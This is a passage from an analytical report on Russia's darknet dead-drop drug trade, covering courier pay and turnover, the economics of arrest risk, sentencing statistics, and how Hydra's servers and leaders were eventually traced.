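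Violence also gave police more leads. An attack leaves a victim with a reason to talk, often a video, and several more criminals whom the shop has hired online and hardly knows. In 2023 police in Belarus arrested 14 enforcers, aged 17 to 25, who worked for one large shop. Investigators alleged that the shop's owners had given the enforcers couriers' passport details. Last month a similar case reached court in Yekaterinburg, where prosecutors accuse a group of young athletes of collecting debts for drug sellers (Мигалин, 2026, *В Екатеринбурге начался суд над бандой «спортиков» из Среднеуральска*).

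It is hard to judge how often shops did this. Two thousand videos is a horrifying number, but it is small compared with the tens of thousands of people who have worked as couriers, most of whom eventually stopped. Shops probably didn't attack every courier who quit, because that would have taken up most of their time.

### How quickly couriers left

The owner with 40 couriers complained of high turnover even though he tried to run "a well-coordinated stable team". He said that only one of the people who had worked for him a year earlier was still there.

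This is one man's recollection. If he also had 40 couriers a year earlier, and they left at a steady rate until one remained, then about a quarter of those remaining left each month and the average courier stayed a little over three months. To keep 40 couriers at work, he would have had to hire about 12 new ones a month, or roughly 150 a year.

Those figures would put a legal delivery firm in trouble, but the dead-drop shop could survive them because it lost little money each time a courier left. If all 150 had left with a 100-gram master stash worth 70,000 rubles, the shop would have lost 10.5 million rubles in a year, about an eighth of its turnover. The real loss was presumably much smaller, because many couriers must have left between stashes or after stealing only a few packages. The packages they had hidden stayed on sale, since the shop had the locations and photographs. New recruits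 needed a manual and a chat account, and they never had to meet a colleague or learn who the customers were.

Shops valued some couriers more than others. When police arrested one of the most efficient couriers at the Moscow operator's shop, the shop paid a bribe and the police released the courier. An experienced courier who stole nothing and drew few complaints was evidently worth more than the cost of recruiting a replacement. A woman who had opened a shop on Hydra said that owners also warned each other about unreliable workers. These warnings would have worked best against couriers whose documents the shops had seen, because anyone else could reapply under a new account name.

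### What a drop paid

A shop owner who had been a courier on Hydra in 2018 told Daly and Shortis that he had earned about 300 rubles a drop then. By 2024 the usual rate was about 800. At that rate, one former courier made about 50,000 rubles a week from 10 to 15 drops a day. *В Первоуральске вынесли приговор по делу о наркотрафике* (Призова, 2026) reports similar earnings in a court case from the Urals, where two men received about 1.4 million rubles between them for work from January to April 2025, or roughly 40,000 rubles a week each. They stored and repackaged drugs as well as moving them, so their job was closer to a warehouse keeper's than a courier's.

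The rise from 300 to 800 rubles may partly reflect which drugs couriers were carrying. Galina also gave 300 rubles as her usual rate on Hydra, but said couriers were paid 600 to 1,000 rubles a gram for mephedrone and cocaine. Pay depended on the amount hidden too. In 2021 one shop offered 2,000 rubles to hide ten grams of mephedrone and 2,500 to hide two grams of cocaine. OCCRP quotes a report by the research firms Flashpoint and Chainalysis that gives a much higher figure, up to $400 a day, but for couriers who buried cash for sellers to dig up.

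In 2024 a gram of mephedrone sold for anywhere from 2,300 rubles in major cities to 6,000 in Siberian cities such as Kemerovo. A courier's fee of 800 rubles was 13 to 35 percent of the price of a one-gram package. The shop had bought that gram for about 700 rubles, so it paid more to have the drug hidden than for the drug itself. Hiding a gram also cost more than buying it in 2018, when the wholesale price was 200 to 230 rubles.

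Most couriers earned less than 50,000 rubles a week. If the owner's 40 couriers had each made 60 drops a week at 800 rubles, he would have paid them about 100 million rubles a year, more than the 80 to 90 million his shop took in. Even if he sold only one-gram packages at the lowest price of 2,300 rubles, his couriers averaged fewer than 20 sales a week each, so for many of them this must have been a side job.

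### Did the pay cover the risk?

In "Risks and Prices" (1986), Reuter and Kleiman gave a general explanation of why drug work pays what it does. They argued that people sell drugs mainly to make money and almost anyone can start, so people keep entering the business until it pays no better than their other options, after allowing for the danger. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, compare this extra pay for danger with the higher wages of miners and deep-sea divers. They cite an estimate that compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent of the American retail price of cocaine in 1990, and compensation for physical risk another 33 percent.

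Applied to a courier, the idea gives a minimum rate of pay:

pay per drop ≥ ordinary pay for the same time + (chance of arrest per drop × cost of an arrest)

The chance of arrest per drop is unknown, but the other terms allow an estimate of how high it could be before the job stopped being worthwhile. Three assumptions are needed:

- The courier makes 60 drops a week, or 12 a day for five days.
- The courier could earn 25,000 rubles a week in an ordinary job. Daly and Shortis describe 50,000 as more than double the average weekly wage, so this is slightly generous.
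- An arrest always leads to five years in prison, and costs the courier five years of ordinary wages and nothing else.

At 25,000 rubles and 60 drops a week, ordinary pay comes to about 417 rubles a drop. The shop pays 800, which leaves a premium of 383 rubles for the risk. Five years of lost wages are 25,000 × 52 × 5, or 6.5 million rubles. That is about 17,000 times the premium, so the premium covers the risk only if police catch the courier less than once in about 17,000 drops. A courier making 60 drops a week would take more than five years to make that many.

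The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Premium per drop | Cost of an arrest | Drops per arrest needed to break even | Years of work at 60 drops a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 383 rubles | 6.5 million rubles | 17,000 | 5.4 |
| Courier could earn only 15,000 rubles a week elsewhere | 550 rubles | 3.9 million rubles | 7,100 | 2.3 |
| Shop pays 1,000 rubles a drop | 583 rubles | 6.5 million rubles | 11,100 | 3.6 |
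| Sentence of 7 years and 7 months | 383 rubles | 9.9 million rubles | 25,700 | 8.2 |

The last row uses the sentence that a Sochi court gave a 64-year-old courier (Нещименко, *В Сочи вынесен приговор курьеру наркоторговцев*). The second row shows why poor recruits were cheap for shops. Someone with bad job prospects gives up less to become a courier and, by this method, also loses less by going to prison. Taken to its limit, the method implies that an unemployed person loses nothing by going to prison, which is absurd. A fuller calculation would include the misery of prison, the criminal record, the risk of a beating and the loss of any earnings that the court confiscates, as it did in the Urals case. If recruits understood the risk of a beating, shops would have had to pay them more, so the enforcers would have cost a shop more than their fee.

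Few couriers stayed anywhere near five years. The owner's figures imply a stay of about three months, in which a courier making 60 drops a week would hide about 850 packages. The premium was adequate only if the chance of arrest over that period was no more than about one in twenty. At that rate, arrests would explain only seven or eight of the roughly 150 couriers the owner lost each year. A Russian journalist told Daly and Shortis that young couriers "often get caught". If the true figure was well above one in twenty, couriers with ordinary job prospects were working for too little.

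### Why recruits might misjudge the danger

In *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction* (2003), Caulkins and MacCoun argue that drug sellers often make this mistake. The paper starts with a calculation that fits the theory well. Street dealers in Washington, DC, in the 1980s made about $27,000 a year. Subtracting the expected cost of injury, death and prison left about $5,500, or $6.65 an hour. Dealers who also had legal jobs typically earned $7 an hour in them.

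But a new dealer decides only whether to buy and sell one batch, which typically takes between a few hours and a week. In Caulkins and MacCoun's example, a dealer has a better than 99 percent chance of getting through one batch without arrest or death, but a 64 percent chance of getting through the 60 batches that make up a year. Someone who would refuse the risk of a full year might well accept the risk of one batch, and then accept it again the following week.

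Early success makes this worse. Nine out of ten dealers in the example get through three months without trouble, and people who have broken a law without getting caught tend to lower their estimate of the risk. The dealers also get used to the income, so stopping starts to feel like a loss, and people are more willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

The same applies to couriers, who could learn little from experience. If the real risk were five times the break-even level above, or one arrest in about 3,400 drops, a full-time courier would have about a 60 percent chance of arrest within a year. Yet the chance on any given day would be about one in 280, and nearly four in five couriers would complete their first 850 drops without being arrested. Most of them would conclude that the job was less dangerous than people said.

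Hydra's couriers had even less information about their risk of arrest than street dealers. Caulkins and MacCoun point out that dealers underestimate the risk partly because those in prison are out of sight, but a street dealer at least notices when someone disappears from the corner. Couriers were kept secret from each other, so they could not betray or warn each other. If police caught the person who had hidden packages in the same park a month earlier, the shop had no reason to tell the new courier.

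Аргументы Недели's *Молодёжь в наркосети* (2026) calls it naive to believe that people who answer these advertisements do not know the work is criminal. Galina knew that she was carrying enough mephedrone for a 15-year sentence. After walking past a group of police officers with it, she hid behind a garage and wept, and she later went into the business for herself. But couriers had no good way to find out how likely they were to be caught.

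There is also evidence against the idea that drug workers misjudge small risks in this way. People often give unlikely disasters too much weight, which should deter them from the work. Caulkins and MacCoun concede that a seller who did so to the usual degree would turn down every version of the gamble they describe, but they argue that not everyone has to underestimate the risk. A shop that needed 12 new couriers a month could find them among the most optimistic people, or among those who needed money before the end of the week.

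Broader evidence from the United States also suggests that pay does not simply follow risk. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the drug cost only a quarter as much. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest raises prices, though it had few studies to draw on and all had serious problems. Misjudgement need not be the whole explanation, because sellers may have become more efficient over those years, or shops and gangs may have found people with less to lose.

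Russian couriers' pay per drop rose by a factor of 2.7 between 2018 and 2024, while the wholesale price of mephedrone more than tripled. Shops may have raised pay because the work had become more dangerous, or only to keep up with inflation. Either way, they could keep hiring at 800 rubles as long as enough new people believed they would quit before the police caught them.

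## Why did mass arrests of couriers not stop the trade?

Police could catch couriers without knowing anything about the shops that employed them. Couriers kept using the same sorts of hiding places, and a Russian lawyer told Daly and Shortis that officers regularly patrolled the popular ones, hoping for an easy arrest. Some officers waited at the edges of cities for people with shovels. Anyone they stopped might be a courier, a customer or a thief looking for other people's packages, and the photographs on the person's phone could show which.

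Years of arrests did not stop the trade, though it might have grown faster without them. Cases involving mephedrone in Moscow's courts nearly tripled, from 690 in 2020 to 1,940 in 2023. Hydra took in more than $1.3 billion in 2020. In 2023, the year after it closed, Russian darknet markets together took in about $1.5 billion, by TRM Labs' conservative estimate.

### What couriers faced in court

Two articles of Russia's criminal code cover most drug cases. Article 228 applies to people who buy, keep, carry or make drugs without intending to sell them, and article 228.1 to people who produce, sell or send them. Hiding packages for a shop counts as supply under article 228.1, which carries between four years and life, according to *Pamyatki ANTINARKO*, a leaflet on a Russian school's website. (Daly and Shortis treat selling as part of article 228, but the 15-year maximum they give is the one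 for possession.)

The sentence depends heavily on weight. Kommersant's *«Народная» наркотическая в цифрах и графиках* (2025) lists three bands for possession:

- A "significant" amount brings anything from a fine to three years in prison.
- A "large" amount brings three to ten years.
- An "especially large" amount brings ten to fifteen years.

The "large" band starts at 2.5 grams of heroin or one gram of amphetamine. Shops on Kraken, one of Hydra's successors, sold amphetamine in packages of one to ten grams, so a customer could reach that band with a single order.

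Daly and Shortis describe prison terms of five to ten years as common. Some couriers got more, including one who was 18 when police caught him and was sentenced to 13 years. A courier serving seven years in Siberia had seen an advertisement for the job while buying drugs online after he left the army. People with drug convictions also find it harder to get out early, according to Arseny Levinson, a lawyer who runs a legal aid service for young people arrested on drug charges.

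According to Levinson's analysis of official statistics, more than half of those convicted of drug trafficking were aged 18 to 25. Russian courts also jailed 3,605 teenagers for drug offences between 2013 and 2020, about 450 a year.

### How many of those convicted were couriers?

There is no known count of how many Hydra couriers Russian courts convicted. Published court figures give the article of the criminal code, which does not show the convicted person's job or the market involved.

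The fullest recent breakdown is Kommersant's, for 2024. Courts convicted 69,900 people of drug offences that year, nearly 14 percent of everyone they convicted. There were 50,800 people convicted under article 228 and just under 20,000 under article 228.1. (These add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because courts convicted some people under both.)

The larger group is mostly people caught with drugs for themselves, including customers who had just collected a package. The smaller group includes couriers, but also chemists, carriers, warehouse keepers and dealers who did not use the internet. The number of couriers convicted in 2024 was therefore probably well below 20,000. Other couriers may have been counted in the larger group because prosecutors could not prove that they meant to supply drugs. Hydra had been closed for about two years by then, so most of the couriers in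 these figures must have worked for shops on other markets.

Court figures for 2025 came out late. In July 2026 the Supreme Court's Judicial Department was still not publishing them, according to Радио Свобода's *Число осуждённых по статьям о терроризме в России за год удвоилось* (2026). By October, Вести.ru's *Количество осужденных за повторное нетрезвое вождение снизилось в 2025 году* was quoting them, but the figures it gave were for drink-driving.

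Police figures are more recent, but they count offences rather than people. The number of drug sales that police detected rose by 17 percent in 2025, according to *Число выявленных фактов сбыта наркотиков в России за 2025 год выросло* (Калинина, 2026). But recorded drug offences of all kinds fell by 40.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to *В России число преступлений в сфере наркоторговли сократилось на 40,6%* (Ведомости, 2026).

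The sudden fall in drug crimes does not prove that the arrests worked, because a change in how police spend their time or record offences could also produce one. Detected cases of drug production rose by 12.1 percent in the first half of the year, according to Парламентская газета's *В России почти на 40% сократилось число наркопреступлений* (2026). In October the acting head of the Interior Ministry's drug department said that home-made synthetic drugs, sold mainly online, still dominated the market (Третьяк, *Подпольное производство и сеть* (2026)).

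### Four explanations

Packages kept appearing even though police kept arresting the couriers who hid them, and the arrests seldom led police to the shop owners. These two facts may need separate explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers knew too little | Investigators follow leads from couriers and get no further than an account name | Police who try to trace owners through couriers often succeed |
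| Shops replaced couriers faster than courts jailed them | Arrests make little difference to supply, though couriers' pay may rise | Packages stay scarce after police arrest many couriers |
| Superiors rewarded police for the number of arrests, and some officers took bribes | Officers choose easy cases and ignore leads that would take months to follow | Officers often spend months on cases that yield one or two arrests |
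| Police lacked the skill, foreign help or will to go higher | Police fail against shops and markets, or hardly try | Russian police repeatedly reach the people in charge |

### Why the packages kept appearing

The American drug-policy scholar Mark Kleiman, who co-wrote "Risks and Prices", set out the replacement argument in 1997. When a drug dealer goes to prison, someone else can make money by serving their customers, so most of the dealing continues. Imprisoning a burglar does prevent burglaries, because nobody else has a particular reason to commit them instead. Arrests can still reduce the drug trade if they make the work so dangerous that sellers have to pay much more to replace the people arrested.

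Dead-drop shops filled vacancies unusually easily because they were constantly hiring. A rise in arrests might have made little difference to the owner with 40 couriers, whose account implied that he hired about 150 new ones a year. If police accounted for seven or eight of the 150 yearly departures, doubling the arrests would have raised the number of recruits he needed to about 158 a year. Ten times as many arrests would have raised it to about 218, or four a week.

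By then, police would have been catching about a third of everyone he hired. Even recruits who never met each other would probably have heard that the job usually ended badly, and he would have had to pay them more. So there must be some level of arrests at which shops can no longer replace the couriers they lose. Shops were still hiring couriers at 800 rubles a drop in 2024, which suggests that police had not reached that level.

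It is harder to say whether this was true of the whole country. If the country had 20,000 couriers and they left as quickly as this owner's did, shops would have hired about 75,000 people a year. Even if everyone convicted under article 228.1 had been a courier, the recruits would have outnumbered them by almost four to one. But a workforce of 1,900, the upper end of the estimate from Hydra's listings in April 2020, would have needed about 7,100 recruits a year. Police might then have been catching a substantial share of them, depending on how many of the 20,000 people convicted were couriers.

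The trade continued while couriers went to prison, so other people must have taken over their work. The replacement argument also explains why this was easy, and the same reason applies to shop owners. One owner had opened a shop with 100,000 rubles, so many people could afford to replace a shop that closed.

The German police bypassed the couriers and closed Hydra itself, but within two years four large markets had taken its place. If the couriers' ignorance had been the trade's main protection, the seizure should have done lasting damage. Knorre writes in his Vital City essay that darknet markets elsewhere lasted an average of 232 days before closing and that new ones kept opening.

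Replacement cannot explain why a particular owner stayed free. A shop that loses its couriers can hire more, but an owner in prison gains nothing when somebody else opens a shop. Similarly, Hydra did not come back when its successors did well.

### Arrest targets and bribes

Russian police work under performance quotas, and several of Daly and Shortis's interviewees thought this explained why so few senior people were caught. Officers could meet their targets by arresting the most visible workers. An officer who waits in a park known for dead drops may have a case by evening, but trying to identify a shop's owner may take months and leave the officer with nothing to report.

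Daly and Shortis cite research by Knorre and by the economist Ekaterina Travova as part of a growing body of evidence that the quotas put police under pressure to manipulate the recorded weight of drugs to reach a higher sentencing band. If an officer records 2.6 grams of heroin instead of 2.4, for example, the suspect faces a sentence of at least three years instead of at most three.

This shows that some officers probably cheat to improve their results, but not that they had a lead to a shop's owner and dropped it. Courts convict more than twice as many people under article 228 as under 228.1, but this is also weak evidence for the quota explanation. A courier who hides a dozen packages a day serves many customers, so police would probably catch more customers than couriers even if nobody counted arrests.

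Bribery could also protect shops, because officers who take money may leave people alone even after identifying them. Many interviewees said that shops paid police to release couriers or ignore the trade. In June 2024, Russian authorities arrested a senior anti-drug detective for taking bribes from a local dealer. In numerous cases, police and other officials have also run online drug shops themselves.

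When the Moscow shop bought the release of one of its best couriers, somebody had to negotiate and pay on its behalf, so the officers had some contact with a person above the courier, or at least with an intermediary. They could have tried to use that contact to investigate the shop, but they took the money instead. The contact may have been only another chat account, and one former operator's story is weak evidence of how often this happened.

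Some interviewees suspected much wider collusion between police, sellers and drug producers. Daly and Shortis present this as speculation. Bribes to local officers could explain why particular couriers or shops escaped, but they are a less convincing explanation for why a national market with thousands of shops lasted seven years.

### Skill, foreign help and will

Police were slow to notice that the trade had moved online. A retired officer said in 2016 that they had expected only a few technically advanced people to use the darknet, but that within two years almost all drug dealing in the big cities had moved there. The government promised in 2016 to find a way to identify Tor's users, but never did. An academic told Daly and Shortis that the authorities were not investing in the advanced undercover operations needed to close a shop or a market.

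Lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain why the arrests failed to stop the trade, because police seem not to have used some of the specialists they had. The lawyer who described the patrols said he knew an investigator in the Interior Ministry's cybercrime unit whom nobody had ever asked to help with a darknet drug case. This is second-hand testimony about one person, but a force that was trying hard and failing for technical reasons would presumably have asked its own specialists for help.

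Foreign cooperation mattered because Hydra's servers were in Germany, where Russian police could not seize them on their own. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a joint operation was unlikely. The war also gave Russia's police and security services other priorities. The war may help explain why Hydra's successors have done so well, but it cannot explain most of Hydra's history, because Hydra had been open for nearly seven years when the invasion began.

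Police could also reach some people connected with the market. A week after the German operation, Russian authorities in Moscow arrested the man accused of administering its servers.

Knorre doubts that Russian police ever tried to close Hydra, and he contrasts this with how harshly Russia prosecutes drug use and dealing. Russia once had a separate drug-control agency, but the government abolished it when Hydra was still new and gave its duties to the Interior Ministry. A Russian journalist thought this had made the work less effective. One shop owner said the people running the country had other priorities.

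Daly and Shortis suggest why the authorities might have tolerated such a large problem. Unlike some drug markets elsewhere, these did not cause public shootings between gangs, and shops were importing fewer drugs. Police could still meet their arrest quotas, so a government that judged its drug policy by the number of arrests could have thought it was doing well. This makes the third and fourth explanations hard to separate, since the quotas may be one reason the police lacked the will to pursue people above the couriers.

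Besides couriers, police arrested laboratory workers and carriers, and their raids occasionally closed a shop. Interviewees said that the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic security agency, had put more pressure on the trade in Moscow and St Petersburg. In one of the largest cases, though, police were looking for stolen cars when they accidentally found a laboratory that had made three tons of alpha-PVP, a synthetic stimulant.

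### Was the couriers' ignorance ever tested?

An anonymous shop owner told Daly and Shortis that police close roughly five or six of the thousands of online shops each year, "but the owners are almost never arrested." The owner made this estimate without access to police records and may have wanted to make the business sound safe. If the estimate is about right, police close around one shop in a thousand each year, since Daly and Shortis counted more than 5,000 shops on just two markets.

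That is about one closed shop for every 3,600 people convicted under article 228.1 in 2024. This ratio alone does not show that couriers were unable to lead police to anyone important, because the number of shops closed through couriers depends on both how often police try to trace a shop and how often they succeed.

Suppose that all 20,000 people convicted were couriers and that police traced every closed shop through one of them. If police tried to trace the shop in every case, they succeeded only once in 3,600 attempts, and the couriers' ignorance protected the shops almost perfectly. But if each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success at each of the two links from courier to owner, as in the invented example earlier, police would succeed once in 100 attempts. The same number of closed shops would then mean that they had tried in only one case out of 36. If they had tried in every case,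 they could have reached about 200 owners a year.

Both assumptions about the convictions are certainly wrong, since many of the 20,000 people convicted were not couriers and police found some shops in other ways. Correcting the assumptions would change the numbers but would not show how often police tried to find shops through couriers.

Testimony suggests that serious attempts to investigate beyond the couriers were uncommon. Most of it comes from lawyers, journalists, academics and drug sellers, who see police investigations from outside and may not hear about the ones that fail. Police sometimes announce that they are looking further, but these announcements do not show how much work follows. In June 2026, for example, after arresting a 44-year-old man in Moscow with more than 100 grams of drugs, police said they were checking his links to larger supply channels (Третьяк, *«Посылка» из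 мессенджера* (2026)).

On this evidence, the best explanation of why the packages kept appearing is that shops replaced the couriers who were arrested. It is much less certain why police failed to reach shop owners, but arrest targets and a lack of will together probably explain more of that failure than the couriers' ignorance does. The shops were well designed to keep couriers ignorant, but the design may look stronger than it was because nobody tried very hard to get past it.

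The explanations may have reinforced each other. An officer who expected a courier's phone to lead only to an account name had little reason to spend months investigating it, especially when another arrest would count for as much. So the couriers' ignorance could have protected owners by discouraging investigations, even if a determined investigator would often have succeeded.

Police case files could help settle whether the couriers' ignorance protected the owners. They might show how often officers asked a cryptocurrency exchange who owned the wallet that had paid a courier, or compared the accounts that several arrested couriers had dealt with. If officers did this routinely and still could not identify anyone, the couriers' ignorance was a barrier. If they rarely did it, the low number of owners arrested is weak evidence of how much the couriers could have given away.

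## How were shop owners and Hydra's administrators eventually caught?

Police eventually caught one of Hydra's founders, the man who allegedly ran its servers, and the leaders of a large shop. In the cases where we know how they did it, they started from computers or a shipment of drugs rather than from a courier. Couriers may have helped in the others. In one case, packages from dead drops became evidence against an administrator whom the couriers had probably never heard of.

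| When | Whom or what police reached | How | Part that couriers played |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2021 | Stanislav Moiseyev and others in the XTC shop | Unclear | Unknown |
| April 2022 | Hydra's servers in Germany | A technical investigation | None known |
| April 2022 | Dmitry Pavlov, who allegedly ran the servers | Unclear, but the evidence included bills, an email account and payments from Hydra | None known |
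| Spring 2024 | Alexey Baykov, a co-founder of Hydra | Unclear | Packages from dead drops served as evidence |
| From August 2025 | Five alleged moderators of a darknet drug forum | Unclear | None known |
| August 2026 | Two owners of a small shop in Crimea | Police intercepted a parcel of drugs | Police caught the courier too, but did not start with him |

### The servers and the company that rented them

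German police did not need to know who ran Hydra in order to close it, because a website stops working when someone takes away its servers. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Arrests Alleged Co-Founder of World’s Largest Darknet Marketplace* (2022), the German and American investigations began in August 2021. By the following April, German police had control of the servers and $25 million in bitcoin. (Some American agents must have started earlier, because one of them bought drugs through Hydra in September 2020.)

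Tor hides a server's location from visitors, but the server is still in a building, and someone has to rent it. In April 2022, American prosecutors charged Dmitry Pavlov, a 30-year-old Russian, with conspiring to distribute drugs and launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Olegovich Pavlov* (2022), alleges that his hosting company, Promservice, had leased and administered dozens of servers for Hydra since November 2015. It also alleges that Pavlov had managed web domains since about 2013 for WayAway and LegalRC, two early Russian drug forums that reportedly created Hydra together.

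Much of the evidence consists of ordinary business records. In March and July 2021, a data centre sent monthly invoices of about €10,000 to an email account in Promservice's name. Pavlov logged in to that account at least 500 times in eight months. He also received repeated cryptocurrency payments from Hydra's wallets.

The bill was small for a market that took in an average of more than $100 million a month in 2020. If it covered all 55 servers that German police later seized, each cost about €180 a month, and a data centre would have had little reason to find that suspicious.

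Hydra's administrators could deal with shops through accounts alone, but a data centre needs a customer it can bill. If the prosecutors are right, Promservice was that customer, and it stood between the administrators and the data centre much as a shop operator stood between an owner and the couriers. An operator could work under an account name and abandon it after an arrest, but a company that pays invoices every month leaves other businesses with records it can't delete.

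The evidence in the indictment was meant for a court and does not establish how investigators first came across Pavlov. They may have found the servers then asked who was renting them, followed payments out of Hydra's wallets, or already known him from the two forums. None of the evidence in the indictment came from a courier.

The only drug sale that prosecutors described in detail was made by mail instead of dead drop. A Hydra seller sent about five grams of methamphetamine from Ukraine to an undercover agent's post office box in San Francisco, where it arrived seven weeks later. American agents could hardly have searched a Russian park for a package, and the delivery to San Francisco helped prosecutors bring the case there. In November 2021, agents also tested Hydra's money-laundering service by sending 0.015 bitcoin, then worth roughly $900, through it.

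On April 11, 2022, six days after the indictment, a Moscow court ordered Pavlov's detention on charges of large-scale drug trafficking. He had already denied the American accusations, telling the BBC's Russian service, "We don't administer any sites but only provide servers for rent as intermediaries." The Moscow Times called him an alleged co-founder, but American prosecutors accused him of running the servers, not of founding the market. Russia was unlikely to send him to the United States because the two countries have no extradition treaty.

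Cybersecurity experts told the newspaper that Russia had been investigating Hydra since it opened. If so, Russian investigators spent almost seven years without arresting anyone for running it, then detained a suspect within a week of the Americans naming him. They may have been waiting until the servers were gone, or they may have learned who he was from the American indictment.

### The man who did not found Hydra

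In December 2024 the Moscow Regional Court sentenced Stanislav Moiseyev to life in prison. He was one of the leaders of XTC, a major shop on Hydra, according to Meduza's *Alexey Baykov, co-founder of Hydra, the world’s largest online drug market* (2026), though news outlets in several countries called him Hydra's founder.

Meduza blames a mistake by the court's press office. The Record's *Russia delivers historic life sentence to suspected founder of darknet marketplace* (2024) noted that prosecutors had not publicly connected the case with Hydra. The news agencies TASS and Interfax made the connection, citing anonymous law enforcement sources. ForkLog's *Founder of Hydra Store Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Russia*, which also cites Interfax, correctly described Moiseyev at the time as the founder of a shop on the market. The Moscow Times' *Russia Sentences Alleged Founder of Hydra Darknet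 Market to Life in Prison* (2024) repeated the claim from state media but added that the public did not know who had founded Hydra. By then Baykov, an actual co-founder, had been under arrest for at least six months.

In December 2025 a court reduced Moiseyev's sentence to 23 years. His case is a rare example of Russian police reaching the top of a large shop, but it does not show that they reached the people who ran Hydra. Fifteen other defendants received between 8 and 23 years. Investigators seized almost a ton of drugs, much of it in vehicles, and found laboratories in suspects' homes. Prosecutors said the group had several dozen members, who knew each other only by username.

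The Record's account of the verdict does not explain how police reached Moiseyev. It would be very useful to know whether they worked their way up from couriers. His case went to court in 2021, before German police seized Hydra's servers, so the seizure cannot have led investigators to him. They must have found a way to a big shop's leaders while the market was still running.

If the group had 50 members and police had a one-in-ten chance of identifying each of them separately, police should have expected to find about five. Sixteen went on trial, so something probably connected them, such as an operator's chats, a wallet that paid them all, or a member who decided to talk. Some of them may also have known each other better than the prosecutors thought, particularly if they worked in the same laboratory.

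The laboratories and loaded vehicles suggest that police started with production or transport, where an arrest could expose more of a shop than a courier's arrest would. But police may have found the laboratories only after identifying the people who lived there. The case therefore proves that usernames did not keep a shop's leaders safe, but leaves open whether couriers led police to them.

The investigation also seems to have gone no further than the shop. XTC was the sort of seller that might have had close contact with Hydra's staff, but police made their first arrest in the Hydra case long after Moiseyev's case had reached court. Either XTC's leaders could not identify the administrators, or the authorities were too reluctant to pursue them.

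### The arrest of a co-founder

Russian police arrested Alexey Baykov in spring 2024 at his home in Moscow, two years after Hydra closed. They seized cash and cryptocurrency worth more than 300 million rubles (over $3 million). They also found about five kilograms of drugs, including cocaine, mephedrone and methadone, the Prosecutor General's office said in Lenta.ru's *Создатель крупнейшего наркомаркетплейса перестал быть миллиардером* (2026).

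An administrator had no business reason to keep drugs at home. The five kilograms would have given police a serious case against Baykov even if they had never connected him to a website.

It is unclear how police identified him. The Prosecutor General's account goes straight from the seizure of the servers to the searches of his property. The servers might have held useful records, but they were in Germany, and by then Germany was unlikely to help Russian police. An arrested colleague may have named him instead. According to Kommersant's *В Прикамье возможного основателя Hydra предложили приговорить к 18 годам* (2026), police detained two IT specialists and two organisers, presumably including Baykov, and put three more people on an international wanted list.

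An anonymous accusation also suggests that police may have known about him for some time. Shortly before the sentencing, someone posted confidential records from his case on the darknet and claimed that he had paid law enforcement officers 600 million rubles in bribes, Meduza reports. This is weak evidence, and even if the claim is true, he might have paid after his arrest to get a shorter sentence. But if he was paying officers while Hydra was open, some of them had a way to reach him years before 2024.

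Baykov was still living in Moscow, within reach of Russian police, two years after German police closed his market. Russian police would have had an excuse for not arresting the markets' key employees if they lived abroad, as a Russian journalist had told Daly and Shortis they probably did.

### Old packages, new evidence

The Interior Ministry announced in June 2026 that it had sent the case to court, as Егорова reported in *МВД завершило расследование дела против сооснователя наркоплощадки Hydra* (2026). The file ran to 358 volumes. Baykov fully admitted his guilt, and the court held the trial behind closed doors.

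On November 17, 2026, the court convicted him of creating a criminal organisation, laundering money, and aiding more than 500 drug offences. A few days earlier, Kommersant had put the drug charges at "more than ten" crimes, perhaps because it counted them differently. He was sentenced to ten years in a high-security penal colony and fined 4.8 million rubles. The court also confiscated property worth about a billion rubles (around $12 million). This was less than one percent of the money that passed through Hydra in 2020, although most of that money belonged to the shops.

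The trial took place in Perm, a city near the Urals, because police had found a significant share of the case's packages in one of the city's districts. The next-largest shares were found in the Moscow region, Tatarstan and Belarus. Prosecutors who accuse someone of helping others sell drugs need to show that those people were selling drugs, and a package from a dead drop is good evidence.

The case against Baykov did not need many packages. In April 2020 alone, Hydra's shops advertised more than 800 packages for every offence in his conviction. Police must have found some of the packages in the case by arresting couriers or their customers, since they usually found packages that way. At the time, most of those arrests would have led only to an account name. Once police had identified Baykov in some other way, they could use those packages as evidence against him.

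So compartmentalization gave Baykov much less protection after his arrest than before it. It could stop police from tracing a package to an administrator, but once they had arrested him, they only had to show that the package had been for sale on his market. The usable evidence also grew while Hydra stayed open, because its shops kept hiding packages and police kept finding some.

Baykov's sentence was short for someone in his position. The prosecutor had asked for 18 years, but Baykov had made a plea deal, and Meduza points out that low-level dealers usually get about ten. A courier whom police caught at age 18 got 13 years. Baykov's sentence may have been short partly because he had more information to offer. Plea deals in Russia normally require the defendant to help investigators against other people, and he knew who had run Hydra with him. Couriers knew little about the shop owners,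 which protected the owners but meant that a courier could usually offer only an account name and the locations of a few packages.

### Neighbours and old acquaintances

Hydra's shops hired strangers as couriers through advertisements, but the platform's leaders seem to have chosen each other differently. Lenta.ru's *Раскрыты личности скрывающихся руководителей наркошопа Hydra* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Izvestia, describes their alleged connections.

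The investigators' main remaining suspect is Alexey Kornienko, whom they accuse of organising Hydra with Baykov. His wife owns a flat in the complex where Baykov lived. A second man allegedly kept Hydra's accounts. He worked in information security for the city administration of Khabarovsk, in Russia's Far East, until 2015. A third allegedly exchanged Hydra's cryptocurrency for cash. He had lived near Baykov in Khabarovsk and was later registered near Moscow in the same building as Baykov's partner. Izvestia's *В наркотическом вреду* (2026) describes the suspects as a furniture seller, a joiner and a former IT specialist. All three are still wanted, and no court has tested the accusations against them.

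If the accusations are right, such people had good reason to work with friends and neighbours. A shop that trusted the wrong courier lost a master stash, but a founder who trusted the wrong bookkeeper could lose a large part of the business and held no deposit big enough to cover the loss. For similar reasons, the secure organisation in Manzi and Calderoni's simulation recruited people it already trusted.

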